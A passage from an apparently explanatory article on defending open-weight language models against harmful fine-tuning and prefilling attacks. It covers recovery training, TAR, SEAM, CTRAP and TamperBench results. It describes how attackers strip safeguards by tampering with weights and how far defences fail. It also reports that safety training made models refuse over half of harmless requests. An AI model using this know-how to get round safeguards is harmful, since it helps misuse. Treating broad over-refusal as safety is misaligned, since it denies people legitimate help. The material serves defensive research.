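| Qwen3 8B, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 56.8% |

Both models became much safer, but they also refused more than half of the harmless requests. The log-odds of a safe answer rose by 1.8 for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, while the log-odds of a mistaken refusal rose by 1.0 and 2.0. Much of the safety gain may therefore come from a general increase in refusals. On XSTest, an easier test of the same kind, mistaken refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

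The decision matters more than the assessment. Removing the decision but keeping the assessment reduced safety on every test, and to below the original model's level on the human-written attacks. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new word. An attacker who can write part of the model's output could therefore make its replies less safe by changing the decision. The tests replayed fixed conversations, so they don't show how well the method would work against attackers who adapt to it.

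### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also tried leaving alignment shallow and protecting the few tokens it depends on. They changed the loss used in fine-tuning so that the usual push toward each training token is multiplied by

2 / (1 + R^β)

where R is how many times as likely the token has become since fine-tuning began, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start R is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely, the push weakens. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token of the answer, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, the multipliers are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.89. Training then almost stops changing the second to fifth tokens but continues to teach the model the rest of the answer.

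Tests with other settings show why the limit has to be strict only at the start:

| Fine-tuning of Llama 2 | Attack success after 100 harmful examples | Score after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Loose limit on every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strict limit on every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strict limit near the start only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

A strict limit on every token protected the model by stopping it from learning the mathematics. The targeted limit lowered scores by about four points on mathematics and by less than two on summaries and database queries. It also required raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Without that gradual increase, attack success reached 29.1%.

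This protection works only if the developer runs the fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train them with the ordinary loss instead.

### Simulating the attack in advance

For open-weight models, the protection has to be in the weights before release. One method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), includes simulated attacks in the safety training. An algorithm fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures the result, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Another part of the loss is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. After many repetitions, such attacks should make little progress.

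Recovery training prepares a model for responses that begin harmfully, and TAR prepares it for harmful training. But any such method can simulate only some possible attacks. A real attacker can use different data, larger updates or more steps, and the model may have learned to resist only attacks like the simulated ones.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

A developer can try to make harmful training destroy the abilities that an attacker wants to use, instead of trying to stop that training from working. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) proposes a method called SEAM that does this through the gradients.

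A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise a loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_H be the gradient on harmful examples and g_B the gradient on ordinary ones. A harmful training step of size η changes the loss on ordinary examples by about

−η |g_H| |g_B| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If they point the same way, learning from harmful examples also improves ordinary performance. If they point in opposite directions, cos θ is −1, and every step toward harm makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to make cos θ as low as possible. It also trains the model to refuse and makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way.

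Calculating how a change in the weights would alter the angle normally requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues approximate them by comparing gradients at nearby sets of weights. They trained for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful requests and 4,000 ordinary examples.

The next table shows Llama 2 7B after 250 steps of harmful fine-tuning on kinds of harm that SEAM's training data didn't include. Harm is a classifier's average score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average score on four standard tests.

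| Size of updates, relative to the weakest attack | Ordinary model: harm | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became harmful but kept its abilities. Stronger attacks destroyed the SEAM model's abilities, and its low harm scores partly reflect incoherent answers. In the second row, harm was already low although ability had barely fallen, perhaps because written answers become incoherent before multiple-choice scores fall.

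The SEAM model could still be fine-tuned for legitimate tasks, scoring within 1.5 points of the ordinary model on sentiment, news classification and mathematics. Before any attack, it scored 50.8 on general ability, compared with 51.6 for the ordinary model.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, set a similar trap by looking one step ahead. During safety training, their method:

1. calculates the gradient on harmful examples;
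2. works out where the weights would be after one step of harmful training;
3. measures how strongly a model with those weights would predict a single fixed word, such as "error", whatever the conversation was about.

The full loss is

alignment loss(w) + λ × collapse loss(w − α g_H)

where w stands for the current weights, α is the size of the imagined step and λ is the weight given to the trap. Making the loss small produces a model that behaves well now but would start repeating "error" after a harmful step.

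After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, 65.5% of an ordinary Gemma 2 9B model's answers were harmful, compared with 11.3% for one trained with CTRAP. With CTRAP, average accuracy after legitimate fine-tuning was 0.7 points lower on news classification and the same on mathematics. Safety training took 2.8 times as long, but a developer needs to do it only once.

CTRAP is sensitive to the size of the imagined step. In a test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful at the best step size, but more than 10% were harmful when the step was ten times smaller or larger. Yi and colleagues assume that a company runs the fine-tuning and chooses its settings, but an attacker with the weights could choose steps very different from the imagined one.

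### A higher cost without a pull toward safety

Under SEAM and CTRAP, harmful training still moves a model away from refusal, but it also damages the model's other abilities. Neither method trains the model to tend back toward refusing if it is pushed a little toward harm and then trained further. Ji and colleagues claim that models return to their base behaviour in this way. A model that repeats "error" hasn't become safe in any useful sense, because it can't help with harmless requests either.

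The penalty also matters less to an attacker who has a copy of the original weights, because if an attack destroys the model, they can start again from the copy with different settings. The methods therefore add to an attacker's work mainly by making more attempts fail.

Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that some attacks can avoid the collapse. They count a model as compromised if its harm score is above 10 while its ability is above 30. The weakest attack in the table exceeds both thresholds, with 11.7 for harm and 49.7 for ability. In another test, when 20% of the examples in otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data were harmful, the SEAM model's harm score was 9.5, just below the threshold, and its ability was almost unchanged. An ordinary model scored 76.6 for harm after the same training, so SEAM still helped a great deal, but not by destroying the model's ability. They tested several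 adaptive attacks, but left attacks designed to cause harm while preserving ability for future work.

### What independent tests found

Developers usually choose which attacks to test their own defences against, which makes results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters each, against the same nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one changes its internal activations as it runs.

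For each combination of model and attack, an algorithm tried 40 settings. The researchers reported the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Without that requirement, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. The researchers scored harm from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing the answers were.

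Every model scored at least 0.74 for harmfulness under its worst attack. Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters without special defences, the average over harmful attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85, with or without post-training. In Qwen3, post-trained models were somewhat less harmful after tampering than their base models (0.76 versus 0.84 at 4 billion parameters). In Llama 3, the post-trained models were more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers rather than because they refused less. Ordinary safety training therefore gave little consistent protection against tampering. Models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable in smaller tests.

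Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with built-in defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Part of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. These results are for the post-trained Llama 3 8B unless otherwise marked in the table.

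| Defence | Average harm after harmful tampering |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of no defence |
| TAR | 0.79 |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine (both Llama 3 models) | 0.70 or more |

CTRL and T-Vaccine look slightly better only if one ignores that they lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about what guessing would give. TAR had no effect on the other two models.

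SDD, which is meant to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning, is the closest of these methods to SEAM and CTRAP. Its failure is a reason for caution about both, although Hossain and colleagues didn't test either. A search over 40 settings should also be the hardest kind of attack for a self-destructive model to withstand, because the attacker needs only one setting that makes the model harmful without making it collapse.

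Some of the defences were designed for a weaker threat, in which a customer slips a few harmful examples into data for a fine-tuning service. Hossain and colleagues tested two of them against an attack of this kind, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster reduced harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full attack, harm was at least 0.82 in every case. Tuning the settings also reduced the loss of ability, in one case from 14 points on MMLU-Pro to 8.

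A separate study from May 2026 found that several defences for open-weight models fail against simple attacks.

TamperBench reports the worst result from 40 attempts, which suits a test of what a determined attacker could achieve. This doesn't show that models are easier to make harmful than safe, because nobody gave a defender 40 attempts to make a harmful model safe while preserving its abilities.

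### Prompts, harmless fine-tuning and deliberate tampering

Training can make safe behaviour much harder to undo with a prompt. The clearest example is recovery training, which nearly eliminated one attack with little loss in ordinary usefulness. Training protects less well against unfamiliar attacks. Even after the training in *ShallowDefend*, human-written attacks succeeded about 42% of the time on Llama and 25% on Qwen.

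**Harmless fine-tuning.** Recovery training can also prevent much of the accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on three harmless datasets, with and without recovery training beforehand. The table shows attack success afterwards. It includes runs in which the learning rate rose gradually, which prevents much of the damage even without recovery training.

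| Fine-tuning data | No precaution | Gradual start | Recovery training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Recovery training didn't make the model worse at learning these tasks. SEAM may help too, because its opposed gradients mean that a training step on ordinary data should also make harmful answers less likely. After fine-tuning on harmless requests that sound dangerous, a SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe requests, compared with 90% for an ordinary model.

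The best improvement TamperBench reported on harmless data was smaller. CRL, a defence that changes how a model represents harmful content, lowered average harm from 0.35 to 0.26. But that test searched for the most damaging settings, which someone who harms a model by accident has no reason to do.

**Deliberate tampering.** No post-training method in these tests reliably protects a model from someone who has its weights and tries many settings. Tse, Galeev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint report from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They warn that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards, and that flawed evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge after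 pretraining have sometimes failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, while filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data holds up better.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that before developers publish a model's weights, which they can't withdraw later, they consider how the model could be modified. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason. It first had selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.
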